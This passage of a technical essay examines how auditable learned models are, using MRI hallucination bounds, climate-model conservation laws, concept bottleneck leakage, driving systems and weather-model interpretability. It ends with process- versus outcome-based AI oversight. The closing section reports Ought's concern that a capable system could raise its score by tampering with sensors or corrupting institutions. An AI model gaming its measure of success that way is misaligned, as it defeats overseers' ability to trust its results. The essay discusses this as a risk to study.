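The corrected image therefore fits the data perfectly. Rearranging the correction shows where its contents come from:

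x′ = A⁺y + (I − A⁺A)x

where I is the identity matrix. The first term depends only on the measurements. The second comes from the network and lies in the null space, the set of changes to an image that leave the measurements unchanged. The measurements can neither confirm nor contradict it.

For the two pixels, the measured part is (5, 5) and the network's part is (−2, 2), so the corrected image is (3, 7). Suppose the true values are (7, 3). The corrected image has a residual of zero, but the wrong pixel is brighter. The correction reduced the total squared error only from 34 to 32 because it fixed the sum of the pixels and left the difference between them, which the scanner never measured, as the network produced it.

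In accelerated MRI, the null space contains the stripe patterns that the scanner skipped. The rows 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8, 0, 0, 0 from the earlier aliasing example differ only by such patterns, so data consistency can't distinguish them. Çukur and colleagues show a brain slice reconstructed by five methods. A network with built-in data consistency, trained on other people's scans, suppressed artefacts best but added what they call "a few subtle synthetic features".

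Data consistency still limits the false detail a reconstruction can contain. Real readings contain noise, so a sensible test is whether the residual is smaller than the noise level ε. If the true image and the reconstruction both pass, the readings they predict can differ by at most 2ε. Iagaru and colleagues conclude that a consistent network can only hallucinate details that barely change the readings. If the noise in the two-pixel scan is at most 0.5, no false detail can change the sum by more than 1. An auditor who knows the forward model and the noise level can therefore rule out any false structure that would have changed the readings by more than 2ε.

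### When false details are unavoidable

To find out how large the remaining errors can be, Iagaru and colleagues consider every realistic image that could have produced a given set of readings. They call this the feasible set. Its diameter is the distance between its two most different images.

Suppose the two pixels in a real patient are always either (7, 3) or (3, 7), both of which fit a sum of 10. A network that always returns (7, 3) is right for some patients and wrong by 4 at each pixel for the others. Returning (5, 5) would be wrong by only 2 at each pixel for every patient, but no real patient has those values.

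The same reasoning works for whole images. If a and b are the two most different images in the feasible set and z is the reconstruction, then

‖a − z‖ + ‖z − b‖ ≥ ‖a − b‖

so z must differ from at least one of them by half the diameter or more. Iagaru and colleagues build on this to prove that if a method always returns realistic, consistent images and gives nearly the same answer each time for the same readings, it must hallucinate details of any size up to half the diameter for some possible patient. The result applies to conventional optimisation as well as neural networks. A method whose answer barely changes with noise faces the same limit, so adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, doesn't prevent hallucinations.

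The size of a false detail also has an upper limit. A realistic, consistent reconstruction belongs to the same feasible set as the true image, so the two can't be further apart than the set's diameter. The largest diameter across all possible readings, called the worst-case kernel size, is therefore the largest false detail such a method could produce.

To estimate the diameter, the team takes a collection of images, runs the forward model on each, keeps those that match the readings within the noise, and measures the distance between the two most different. Adding images can raise this estimate but never lower it. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the estimate, but it could exceed the full estimate, because the collection may not include an unusual tumour. A hospital could use the method to prove that a scan is too fast to show certain details reliably, but not to prove that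 it is slow enough.

The amount of noise also affects how often networks hallucinate. In a test on blurred handwritten digits, no two training images had exactly the same low-resolution version. A network trained without noise produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, even though its training data left out three of the ten digits. Networks trained with noise did hallucinate, more often at the higher noise level, because noise hides small differences between digits at low resolution.

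### Testing a detail in a scan or satellite image

Iagaru and colleagues then simulated brain scans at eight times the normal speed, using a collection of more than 16,500 slices. They first searched for pairs of slices that would produce nearly the same readings, but found none close enough. So they made their own pairs by copying a detail from one slice, keeping only the part in the null space, and pasting that into another slice.

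In this way they added and removed blood vessels, replaced a fluid-filled ventricle and added a cyst. The altered slices looked realistic, but when a standard network reconstructed them from simulated readings, its images showed none of the changes, so it would have missed the cyst if that slice had come from a patient.

By contrast, much of the signal from another patient's mass lay outside the null space, so keeping only the part that does not affect the readings distorted the mass. A network whose output agreed with the readings could not have invented the original mass, because that mass would have changed the readings.

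These conditions were harder than those in most hospitals because the team simulated one receiver coil instead of several and sped up the scans much more. The examples therefore don't show how often a hospital scan would hide a cyst. The team also made 2,000 pairs in which only the ventricle differed, and 1,686 met its criteria. The network's worst error was rarely as low as the theoretical minimum but was of the same order of magnitude.

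A radiologist could use the pasting method to check a suspicious spot. Software would replace the spot with normal tissue, keeping only the part of the change that lies in the null space. If the spot disappears and the image still looks realistic, the radiologist can't confirm from the readings that the spot is real. If the result looks distorted, the readings contain evidence for the spot. Unlike sFRC, this check doesn't need a full reference scan, so it could restore some auditability in routine use. But it requires a known, linear forward model, and someone has to choose which detail to test and judge whether the result looks realistic. If the test is inconclusive, a slower scan with more readings would shrink the null space.

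The team applied the same ideas to a diffusion model that sharpens images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, turning 10-metre pixels into 2.5-metre ones. Changing the condition of some buildings in the sharpened image barely altered the low-resolution image, so no network could determine from the low-resolution image which version was correct. When the team tried to remove a group of houses, the null-space part of the change only blurred them, so the satellite image contained evidence that they existed.

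The automatic search that had failed for brain scans worked here because the team could split 179 images into more than 160,000 small patches. The diffusion model's worst errors were close to the theoretical minimum. It tended to predict values near the middle of the feasible set, like the answer (5, 5), which limits the worst error but makes the image less sharp.

### Exact conservation in a climate model

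Climate modellers have a strong reason to enforce conservation laws exactly, because small errors can add up over decades. If a learned component creates energy from nothing, the false heating may exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem for a network that predicts how clouds and convection heat and moisten a column of air.

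The network predicts all but four of its outputs directly. Fixed layers then calculate the last four from the conservation of energy, water, sunlight and infrared radiation. For example, the sunlight that enters the top of the column must equal the total that the air and the ground absorb. If 240 watts per square metre enter and the network predicts that the air absorbs 80, the layer calculates 160 for the ground.

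Now suppose the network wrongly predicts 100 for the air. The layer calculates 140 for the ground, and the budget still balances, even though one output is 20 too high and the other 20 too low. The team derived the general result that, under exact conservation, any remaining errors in the quantities a law connects must cancel out. As with the two pixels, the law fixes the total but not how it is split.

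In tests on a simulated ocean-covered planet, the exact layers satisfied the laws to about a billionth of a percent. The network with these layers had a mean squared error within 3% of the best unconstrained network's. When the team used a penalty instead, increasing its weight reduced violations of the laws but made predictions less accurate. An unconstrained network could violate the laws more than a simple linear regression did.

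The exact layers also improved predictions of the total heating and moistening in the energy budget, though not of its separate components. The outputs that the layers calculated had larger errors than in other versions of the network, but giving those outputs more weight during training removed the excess error. Obeying the conservation laws didn't guarantee good predictions for a warmer climate, so an auditor would still have to test those separately.

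### Sharing the work with a solver

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) introduced NeuralGCM, which divides the calculation between a solver and a network. The solver uses equations to calculate the large-scale movement of air, heat and moisture. At regular intervals, the network uses the conditions in each vertical column of air to predict the combined effect of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale motion. The developers trained the network through the solver on forecasts of up to five days, so it learned to work with the equations.

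Using a solver for transport and a network for local processes restores some of the separation that AIFS and GraphCast lack. Suppose the water in a column of air increases by 3 millimetres in a day. If the solver calculates that wind brought in 5 millimetres, the network must have removed 2. A researcher investigating a humidity error can therefore check the transport and the local processes separately.

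However, the network predicts only the combined effect of rain and evaporation on the column. A net loss of 2 millimetres of water could mean 2 millimetres of rain and no evaporation, or 6 of rain and 4 of evaporation. The 2023 version gives the same output in both cases, so people can't check it directly against a rain gauge. Kochkov and colleagues compared the net amount with ERA5 and found that the average pattern was realistic, but the model underestimated extremes in the tropics. Later work trained NeuralGCM directly on satellite observations of precipitation, so people can check its rain predictions themselves.

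The solver follows the equations of motion, but the division doesn't guarantee that the network also obeys physics. Without further constraints, it could add heat or water that has no physical source. Because the two parts train together, the network may also learn to offset the solver's errors, and an auditor then couldn't treat its output as purely an estimate of rain and radiation.

There is some evidence that the solver helps in unfamiliar conditions. Kochkov and colleagues took versions of NeuralGCM and GraphCast trained on data through 2017 and tested them on weather from the next five years. GraphCast's errors tended to be larger in later years, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. NeuralGCM also kept a more realistic balance between pressure and wind, though ECMWF's physics-based model did slightly better.

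Shen and colleagues argue for similar hybrids in hydrology. A hybrid river model can calculate soil moisture as a step in predicting river flow, so the hydrologist who couldn't explain a flood with a pure network could check whether the soil was saturated. They report that such models can match the accuracy of pure networks with less training data. But they list verifying the physical meaning of the outputs as future work. A hydrologist would still need to compare the calculated soil moisture with readings from a probe in the ground.

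### Imbalance as an early warning

A physical law can give warning of trouble in a model that isn't forced to obey it. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported such a warning in FourCastNet 3, an AI model designed for forecasts of up to about two weeks. They ran it for up to two years by feeding each six-hour forecast back in as the next starting state.

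FourCastNet 3 predicts temperature, humidity and the heights of pressure surfaces separately, and nothing in its design links them. In the real atmosphere, hydrostatic balance does link them, because warmer air takes up more room. For a layer between two pressure levels, the team calculated the residual

r = (R/2)(T₁ + T₂) ln(p₂/p₁) − (Φ₁ − Φ₂)

where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures at the top and bottom, adjusted for humidity, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the geopotentials, and R is the gas constant for dry air. The first term is the thickness that the temperatures imply, and the second is the thickness that the model predicts. If a layer from 50 to 100 hectopascals has a temperature of 203 K but a thickness that fits 200 K, the mismatch is about 61 metres.

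Wang and colleagues calculated the global root-mean-square residual and set a warning threshold equivalent to about 16 metres of height, slightly above the largest value in ERA5 for 2000–2015. Even ERA5 has some imbalance by this measure because the calculation uses only 13 levels.

All 20 runs that started in 2021 failed with numerical errors, 18 within a year. In every run, the imbalance crossed the threshold at least 58 days before the failure, with a median of 66 days. At the crossing, the median error in global surface temperature was only 0.06 degrees, so a check of average temperature would have missed the problem. The useful warning was shorter, because the global surface temperature was typically wrong by more than 10 degrees about 29 days after the crossing.

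The team then built a correction called HADRIAN, which does not change the forecasts until the first crossing. From then on, it moves the heights of the upper pressure surfaces towards balance at every step, by at most a tenth of the remaining distance. It also limits extreme winds in the tropical stratosphere and unusual surface temperatures. All 40 corrected runs, half from 2021 and half from 2023, remained stable for two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed.

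Restoring hydrostatic balance was necessary but often not enough. When the team removed that step from the 2021 runs, all 20 failed. When they kept it but removed the wind limit, 12 failed. Removing the surface temperature limit caused no failures. This is good evidence that the imbalance contributed to the failures, but the strong tropical winds also mattered, and the team doesn't yet know what caused the imbalance or the winds.

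The correction adjusts heights to match the predicted temperature and humidity, so it doesn't show which of these values was wrong. If the layer in the example should have been at 200 K, HADRIAN would make the layer's thickness fit the incorrect 203 K. The corrected runs still stayed close to ERA5, with an average surface temperature 0.14 degrees too low for the 2021 runs and 0.44 degrees too low for the 2023 runs. Five runs continued for 50 years without failing. But FourCastNet 3 receives no ocean temperatures and HADRIAN's limits come from 2000–2015, so these runs represent a climate that doesn't warm.

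The team also tried adapted versions of HADRIAN on five other models, with one corrected run each, and ran three more without it. One of those three, DLESyM, doesn't predict the quantities needed to calculate the residual, so the table leaves it out:

| Model | Crossed the threshold? | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Yes | Arctic became too warm | Seasonal cycle restored, but too cold globally |
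| GenCast | Yes | Failed in the tenth month | Followed the seasons for about 20 months, then cooled sharply |
| Aurora | Yes | Stable but too cold | Smaller cold bias |
| AIFS | Yes | Unphysical extremes from day 38 | Unphysical extremes from day 446 |
| FuXi | Yes | Drifted away from ERA5 | Drifted away sooner |
| Pangu-Weather | No | Cooled and lost most of its Arctic seasonal cycle | Not tested |
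| SFNO | No | Stable, but with weak storms | Not tested |

Aurora crossed the threshold and remained stable, so a crossing doesn't always mean a run will fail. Pangu-Weather had the opposite problem. Its air cooled and its layers thinned together, so the two stayed in balance even though both were wrong. FuXi also lost the balance between pressure and wind, and its surface conditions and total air mass drifted, so correcting the heights alone didn't help.

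### Choosing which laws to enforce

Hydrostatic balance could reveal errors in FourCastNet 3 because the model was not constrained to satisfy it. If its designers had calculated the heights from the temperatures, the residual would always have stayed close to its normal value. The model might have been more stable, but an auditor would have needed another way to detect temperature errors. Chemists lose their energy test in the same way when they rescale atoms' speeds.

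The climate model ACE2-SOM uses an atmospheric model called ACE2. According to the 2026 review by Beucler and colleagues, ACE2 conserves the total mass of dry air and balances the moisture budget exactly, but it doesn't enforce global energy conservation. ACE2-SOM learned from simulations of stable climates with one, two and four times the present amount of carbon dioxide, and it reproduced an unseen climate with three times the present amount.

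Researchers then abruptly quadrupled the carbon dioxide in the model. Its atmosphere reached the final, much warmer climate within about 90 days, far faster than the ocean could warm. The model also violated global energy conservation. In the training simulations, high carbon dioxide had always come with a warm ocean, so the network hadn't learned to separate their effects. The developers trained a later version on many different combinations of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide, which improved the response.

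A comparison with the physics-based model that ACE2-SOM imitates also showed the error, but an auditor can calculate an energy budget without such a model. If the developers had enforced energy conservation, the atmosphere might have warmed more slowly, as it should have. The correction might instead have balanced the budget by changing another output, such as the heat radiated to space, which would have hidden the error and left the false warming in place.

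Developers can both enforce a law and test it if they record how badly the model's output breaks the law before they correct it. In the two-pixel example, they would save the original residual of 2 as well as the final residual of 0. If the scanner developed a fault and read 12, the corrected pixels would add up to 12 and fit the faulty reading perfectly. But the original residual would rise from 2 to 4, and if that happened in scan after scan, an engineer would have a reason to inspect the scanner.

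With HADRIAN, Wang and colleagues measure the imbalance in each raw forecast before adjusting it. In the stable 2021 runs, the raw imbalance exceeded the threshold on at most 6.8% of steps after the correction began, so the network produced nearly balanced forecasts by itself when it received balanced inputs. In the 12 runs that failed without the wind limit, the raw imbalance exceeded the threshold on a median of 94% of steps, even though the correction was still adjusting the heights.

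Penalizing violations of a physical law during training makes that law a weaker test of the network. A large violation is still a warning, but a small one is less reassuring because the network may have learned to make errors that cancel. Developers can avoid this by leaving one law out of training and using it as the test, much as ObsCast's developers kept some weather stations back for testing. For a weather model, they might enforce hydrostatic balance and test the balance between pressure and wind. A climate model that has to run for a century could be useless if energy conservation isn't enforced, so it is better to enforce it and record the violation before each correction.

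## Can checkable steps be kept inside, or read out of, a learned model?

Physics constraints test a model's outputs, but an auditor may also want to know how the model reached them. Developers can train a network to calculate its answer from a readable quantity, such as a list of symptoms. Or they can leave the calculation unchanged and show a readable quantity beside it, like the chemical plant's separate temperature display.

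### Concept bottlenecks

Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee by looking for signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to work in the same order. One part of it, g, turns an X-ray x into scores for ten such signs, called concepts. Another part, f, turns the scores into a grade:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The second part never receives the X-ray. To build such a model, developers take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to ten numbers, and penalise those numbers for differing from radiologists' scores. They can train the two parts separately or jointly. Joint training minimises

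L = error in the grade + λ × error in the concepts

A small λ lets the scores drift away from the radiologists' if that improves the grades.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 3, the joint model's typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. In a second task, naming bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the ordinary network 17.5%.

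A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur can correct the bone-spur score and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten concepts with radiologists' scores, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They also trained a network that outputs the concepts alongside the grade. It was about as accurate, but editing its concepts can't change the grade.

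In principle, a concept bottleneck meets all three conditions for a useful intermediate quantity. For example, "bone spur" has a fixed meaning, the grade depends on it, and a second radiologist can look for the spur on the X-ray.

### Information hidden in the scores

The weak point is the fixed meaning, because f receives a score rather than a yes or no. Suppose joint training produces a bone-spur score of 0.98 for severe knees and 0.93 for mild ones. A radiologist would read both as "spur present", but f could use the difference to distinguish severe knees from mild ones. Researchers call this leakage. If the radiologist corrects either score to 1, the change also erases the hidden information.

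Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by leaving only one concept in the bottleneck. Models given the radiologists' score for that concept had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which had to estimate the concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their estimates must have carried more than the radiologists' score. Separately trained models saw the same X-rays but did only about as well as those given the true score, so a finer measurement of the same sign could explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

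Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, though. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the team removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct labels for both concepts were always "no" and useless for the task. They first trained a network to score the concepts, without reference to odd and even. A second network then classified the digits from those two scores with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

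This works because the score for "is a 4" depends on how much a digit resembles a 4. A 9 might score 0.05 and a 0 might score 0.001, so the scores contain information about which digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding spare, unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck and removing correlations between concepts, but neither stopped the leakage.

### Stricter bottlenecks and deliberate leaks

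One remedy is to round each score to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way of imposing a real bottleneck. Rounding often makes predictions less accurate, and extra information can still get through. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about an image.

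Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps yes-or-no concepts but also learns which ones tend to occur together. The model named 72.4% of bird species correctly, compared with 67.3% for an ordinary yes-or-no bottleneck, and Park's tests found no leakage.

Park's method also lets one correction update the other concepts. Suppose the model gives a bird equal chances of belonging to a dark group or a pale one. Dark birds have a black crown 90% of the time and a black throat 80% of the time. For pale birds, the figures are 10% and 20%. The chance of a black throat is therefore 50%. If a user confirms a black crown, the chance that the bird is in the dark group rises to 0.9, and the chance of a black throat becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. This makes each correction more useful, but an auditor would need a record of which concepts a person had checked and which the model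 had inferred.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that models often need some leakage because nobody can list every relevant concept. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck named 47.6% of species correctly, while a version with 500 extra unlabelled numbers reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga trained this second version to do well when all its concepts were replaced with their true values, and correcting its concepts then improved its answers as people would expect.

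This argument is a good one if the user is a birdwatcher who wants the right species and a way to correct the model, but it is less helpful to someone investigating a wrong answer, who may find that all 22 concepts are correct and still have to explain 500 unlabelled numbers.

Correcting only some concepts can also do harm, much as replacing one stage of a captioning pipeline did. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user correcting 50 bird concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections. The increases were small, and a new training penalty cut that share to 51.4% and the worst increase by 93%. Still, someone with time to check only three concepts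 can't assume that three accurate corrections will improve the answer.

A low leakage score also doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to make predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and finds almost no leakage in one called ECBM, because ECBM predicts the label from the image, not from the concepts it displays.

### Driving systems trained as a whole

UniAD, a driving system, also keeps readable steps inside one network. It tracks objects, maps the road, forecasts what other road users will do, predicts which space they will occupy, and plans a path. *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced UniAD, calls direct path prediction "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability". It also criticizes separately built modules because their errors accumulate. UniAD's developers therefore trained the modules together, with planning as the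 final goal.

Engineers can compare UniAD's detected objects and forecasts with labelled scenes, as they would in a staged system. But its modules pass learned features to one another instead of those detected objects. According to the supplement to *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving*, the forecasting module receives queries, which are learned lists of numbers for objects and map elements, and a grid of features describing the scene from above. A conventional forecasting module receives a box around each road user.

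Suppose UniAD displays a box around a cyclist three metres from the kerb. The box has a fixed meaning and can be checked against an independent reference, but moving it to one metre from the kerb would not change the forecast. The forecast depends only on the query, the set of numbers from which the network produced the box. To change the forecast, an engineer would have to change the query, and nobody has defined which of its numbers hold the cyclist's position.

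Some of UniAD's successors loosened the connection further. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) asked which modules and connections a driving system needs. They trained perception, prediction and planning side by side on the same scene features, with no module depending on another. The system runs nearly three times as fast, and engineers can switch off modules during driving to save time. Weng and colleagues say it remains as interpretable. Engineers can still display the modules' outputs, but if the car plans the same path with object detection switched off, the list of detected objects can't be the reason for that path. The list shows only that the shared features contain enough information to find the objects.

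Other successors kept more of the interaction between tasks:

| System | What it does with UniAD's modules |
|---|---|
| VAD | Represents the scene as vectors instead of dense grids, which makes it much faster |
| DriveTransformer | Lets the queries for different tasks interact in parallel, not in a fixed sequence |
| UniTeD | Learns perception and planning together, using diffusion for both |

The descriptions of VAD and DriveTransformer come from *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *DriveTransformer* (2025). In *UniTeD* (2026), learning perception and planning together raised the planning score by 2.8 points over a version that kept them separate. Training a network to produce readable outputs can therefore improve its driving, even if the planner doesn't use those outputs directly.

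To audit such a system, engineers need to know how much each module affects the path. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) notes that planning is more sensitive to some modules than others. Its design connects the map, tracking and occupancy modules directly to the planner so engineers can assess each one's effect on driving. They could, for example, cut the tracking connection and see whether the car still slowed for a cyclist.

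They would also need to run that test in a simulator that responds to the car. UniAD's developers compared its planned paths with recordings of human driving, according to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024). In a recording, a bad planned turn doesn't change the camera images that follow, so the comparison can't show how the modules behave after the car makes a mistake.

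### Driving models that write out their reasons

Newer driving models can put their intermediate steps into words. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an earlier system, DriveVLM. Its large vision-language model describes the scene, analyses it and makes a high-level plan. Because this is slow, a faster system handles the moment-to-moment control.

If such a model writes "a pedestrian is crossing, so slow down", anyone can check the first half against the video. It is harder to tell whether the car slowed because of the sentence. If the part that chooses the path also receives the camera images, it can respond to the pedestrian without using the text.

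Engineers could test this by changing the sentence to "the road is clear" while leaving the video unchanged. If the car still brakes, the written reason wasn't necessary for braking, so an investigator can't treat the text as a record of why the car acted. With DriveVLM, the investigator would have to check both that the text changes the high-level plan and that the plan changes what the faster system does.

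*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that labels each image using only a written caption, so the text has to matter. On the classes the model most often got wrong, adding one phrase typical of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. The researchers needed the right answer to choose the phrase, so real users shouldn't expect the same gain, but the test does show that the label depends on the words. A car's planner could also work from text alone, but it would lose anything the text left out, such as a pedestrian's exact position.

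### Reading weather maps from internal states

GraphCast's developers didn't build readable steps into the network between its input and its forecast. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, tried to recover some from GraphCast and two other AI weather models, Aurora and ArchesWeather. Like GraphDOP, all three have an encoder and a decoder, with a series of blocks between them that adjust the latent representation. Each block adds a change to the state it receives:

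Xᵢ₊₁ = Xᵢ + Fᵢ(Xᵢ)

The decoder has learned to read only the final state, and earlier blocks may store the same information differently. The team therefore trained a translator for each block,

X̂_final = WᵢXᵢ + bᵢ

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers that stay the same everywhere on the globe. This is an affine map, meaning that it can only multiply, add and shift the values it receives. The translator estimates the final state from the state after block i, and the model's own decoder turns that estimate into weather maps.

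| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| Squared error with no blocks, compared with assuming no change in the weather | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Approximate size of features changed at the start | 1,500 km | 740 km | 1,700 km |
| Approximate size of features changed at the end | 280 km | 190 km | 800 km |

The error ranges cover most variables. The sizes are for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface and are converted from the wavenumbers that Beylich and colleagues report. Even when every block was skipped, the decoded maps contained large-scale waves much like those in the finished forecast. Later blocks mostly made smaller and finer changes.

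The team also checked geostrophic balance. At scales above about 1,000 kilometres, the winds were already close to balance in the earliest maps, though ArchesWeather took longer to reach its final balance. At smaller scales, the imbalance fell by about 30% as more blocks were added. The three networks are very different, yet they behaved similarly.

However, a translator can do some of the forecasting itself. Suppose an early state records a temperature of 10 °C, rising by 0.5 °C an hour. A translator trained to match the six-hour forecast can calculate 10 + 6 × 0.5 = 13 °C, since that takes only multiplication and addition. The decoded map would then show 13 °C even if the network did that calculation later, or never did it that way. All three models receive two successive weather states, so they have information about recent changes. Training a similar affine translator on the raw weather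 maps would help show how much of the early skill comes from the translator.

The translators may also exaggerate the progression from coarse to fine. The team trained them on squared error, which favours blurred but balanced maps, so early maps would tend to be smooth even if the network were already working on small features. Beylich and colleagues suggest that the progression occurs because most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales, so a network reduces its error most by getting those right first. Both explanations could be correct.

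The decoded maps have familiar units, and an auditor can compare them with ERA5. But a map from GraphCast's fifth block is an unfinished forecast for the same hour as the final one, not the weather at some earlier time. If it puts a storm in the wrong place, later blocks may still move it. Because the team only read the internal states, their results can't show that the network used the information in the maps. Koh and colleagues similarly warned that even when concepts can be read accurately out of an ordinary network, it's unclear how to change one inside the network without changing others.

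### Changing a hurricane inside GraphCast

MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found a way to make such a change. They studied the eighth of GraphCast's 16 layers, where the network holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points around the globe. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 512 numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called features:

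v ≈ Wα + b, with at most k of the values in α different from zero

Here v is the list of 512 numbers, each column of W is a feature, and α gives the strength of each feature at that point. The version of the autoencoder used for hurricanes had 4,096 features and could use only 32 at a time.

The autoencoder found features that followed day and night, rainfall, and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) without being given these patterns in advance. Two features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither takes as input nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette stress that this is only a correlation, and a feature that tracked seasonal cooling near the poles might look much the same.

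Autoencoders trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also produced features with daily and seasonal cycles, so a cycle alone isn't evidence that GraphCast has learned anything. Some features in the trained model followed the layout of its internal grid instead of the weather.

Feature 3243 was active around tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, it had an F1 score of 0.48, the score it would get if it found 48% of cyclone locations and 48% of its detections were correct. The best of the original 512 numbers scored 0.01. But the feature might have been responding to any strongly rotating air, or GraphCast might not have used it to predict storms.

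To find out, MacMillan and Ouellette started a forecast of Hurricane Ida on 28 August 2021, when the storm was rapidly strengthening. At every six-hour step for ten days, they multiplied feature 3243 by a fixed factor, from 0.5 to 1.5, and let the rest of the network run normally. Strengthening the feature gave Ida faster winds and lower pressure, and weakening it did the reverse. The storm kept roughly the same path and faded over land, except at the highest setting, where it grew out of control. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly.

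Changing a value inside a network and measuring the effect on its output gives stronger evidence of what the network uses than a readout does. Suppose two numbers inside a network both rise and fall with a storm's strength, but the network uses only one of them to predict the wind. A decoder could read the storm's strength from either, but changing them one at a time would show which one the forecast depends on.

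The altered storms also passed physical checks. Around a hurricane's eye, the inward push from the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward effects of the wind's rotation and the Earth's:

g dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r is the distance from the eye, v is the speed of the circling wind, g is gravity and f depends on latitude. At 27° north and 50 kilometres from the eye, a wind of 40 metres per second needs a slope of about 3.5 metres per kilometre. A wind of 44 metres per second needs about 4.2. At intermediate settings, GraphCast changed the wind and the pressure together, as the equation requires. Errors in hydrostatic balance and in the conservation of air also stayed small, except when the change to the feature was too large.

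This doesn't prove that feature 3243 contains a complete description of a hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that later layers may have corrected an unrealistic change. The experiment also doesn't show what normally makes the feature stronger or weaker, so a forecaster couldn't yet use the feature to explain why GraphCast had underestimated a particular storm. The feature's strength has no physical unit, so it can't be compared with an instrument reading as a pressure in hectopascals can. Researchers would also have to find the feature again if GraphCast were retrained.

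Much of GraphCast also remains unexamined. The network stores information at points and passes it along the connections between them, but the study covered only the points, at one layer. When MacMillan and Ouellette looked for atmospheric blocking, the stalled pressure patterns behind many long heatwaves, their best feature had an F1 score of just 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking across many features, in another layer, or hardly at all.

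## What do these cases imply for supervising AI by its steps?

Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary words before they answer, so people can read the steps without the translators and autoencoders that GraphCast required. People who train and supervise AI systems can judge the process, as a maths teacher does when giving marks for working, or judge only the final answer. These approaches are called process-based and outcome-based oversight.

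### Ought's argument

In a 2022 essay for Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for judging AI systems by their steps. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people split a task into parts they understand and supervise each part directly. At the other, developers train the whole system for its final score.

One of their examples is an AI that advises a business. An outcome-trained adviser learns from the profits that followed past decisions. A process-trained adviser learns to propose decisions that a manager with good tools would approve in advance. A system in between might use predicted profits only to choose among proposals that the manager already likes.

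Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that people already trust many results because they understand the method. Archaeologists never saw anyone make a two-million-year-old stone tool, but they can estimate the age of the sediment around it from minerals that record the Earth's past magnetic field. Ought wanted AI to review scientific studies in a similar way. To find out whether iron supplements help, the system would list candidate studies, check whether each one addressed the question and had a sound design, discard the poor ones and combine the rest. A reader who doubted the conclusion could see which studies the system had discarded.

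The essay gives two main reasons to prefer this approach. First, some tasks, such as predicting a policy's effects over decades, have no outcomes to train on. Second, a system trained on a measure of success may find a way to raise the measure without doing what people wanted. Stuhlmüller and Byun fear that a very capable system could get a high score most easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

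The essay also concedes that on any single measure, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training". Computer vision and language processing both started with structured systems, and end-to-end systems overtook them. The essay predicts strong pressure to tune every component for the overall score. This would erode the components' separate meanings, as joint training can do to a pipeline's stages.

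The argument also assumes that people can split a hard task into short ones that make sense separately, and that approving each one makes the result trustworthy. There is reason to doubt this, since the 70 teams that analysed the same brain scans reached conflicting answers through steps that mostly looked reasonable.

### The first experiments

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,118 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and tested it on another 1,319. In the outcome-based version, the model generated many solutions and learned from those that reached the right final answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

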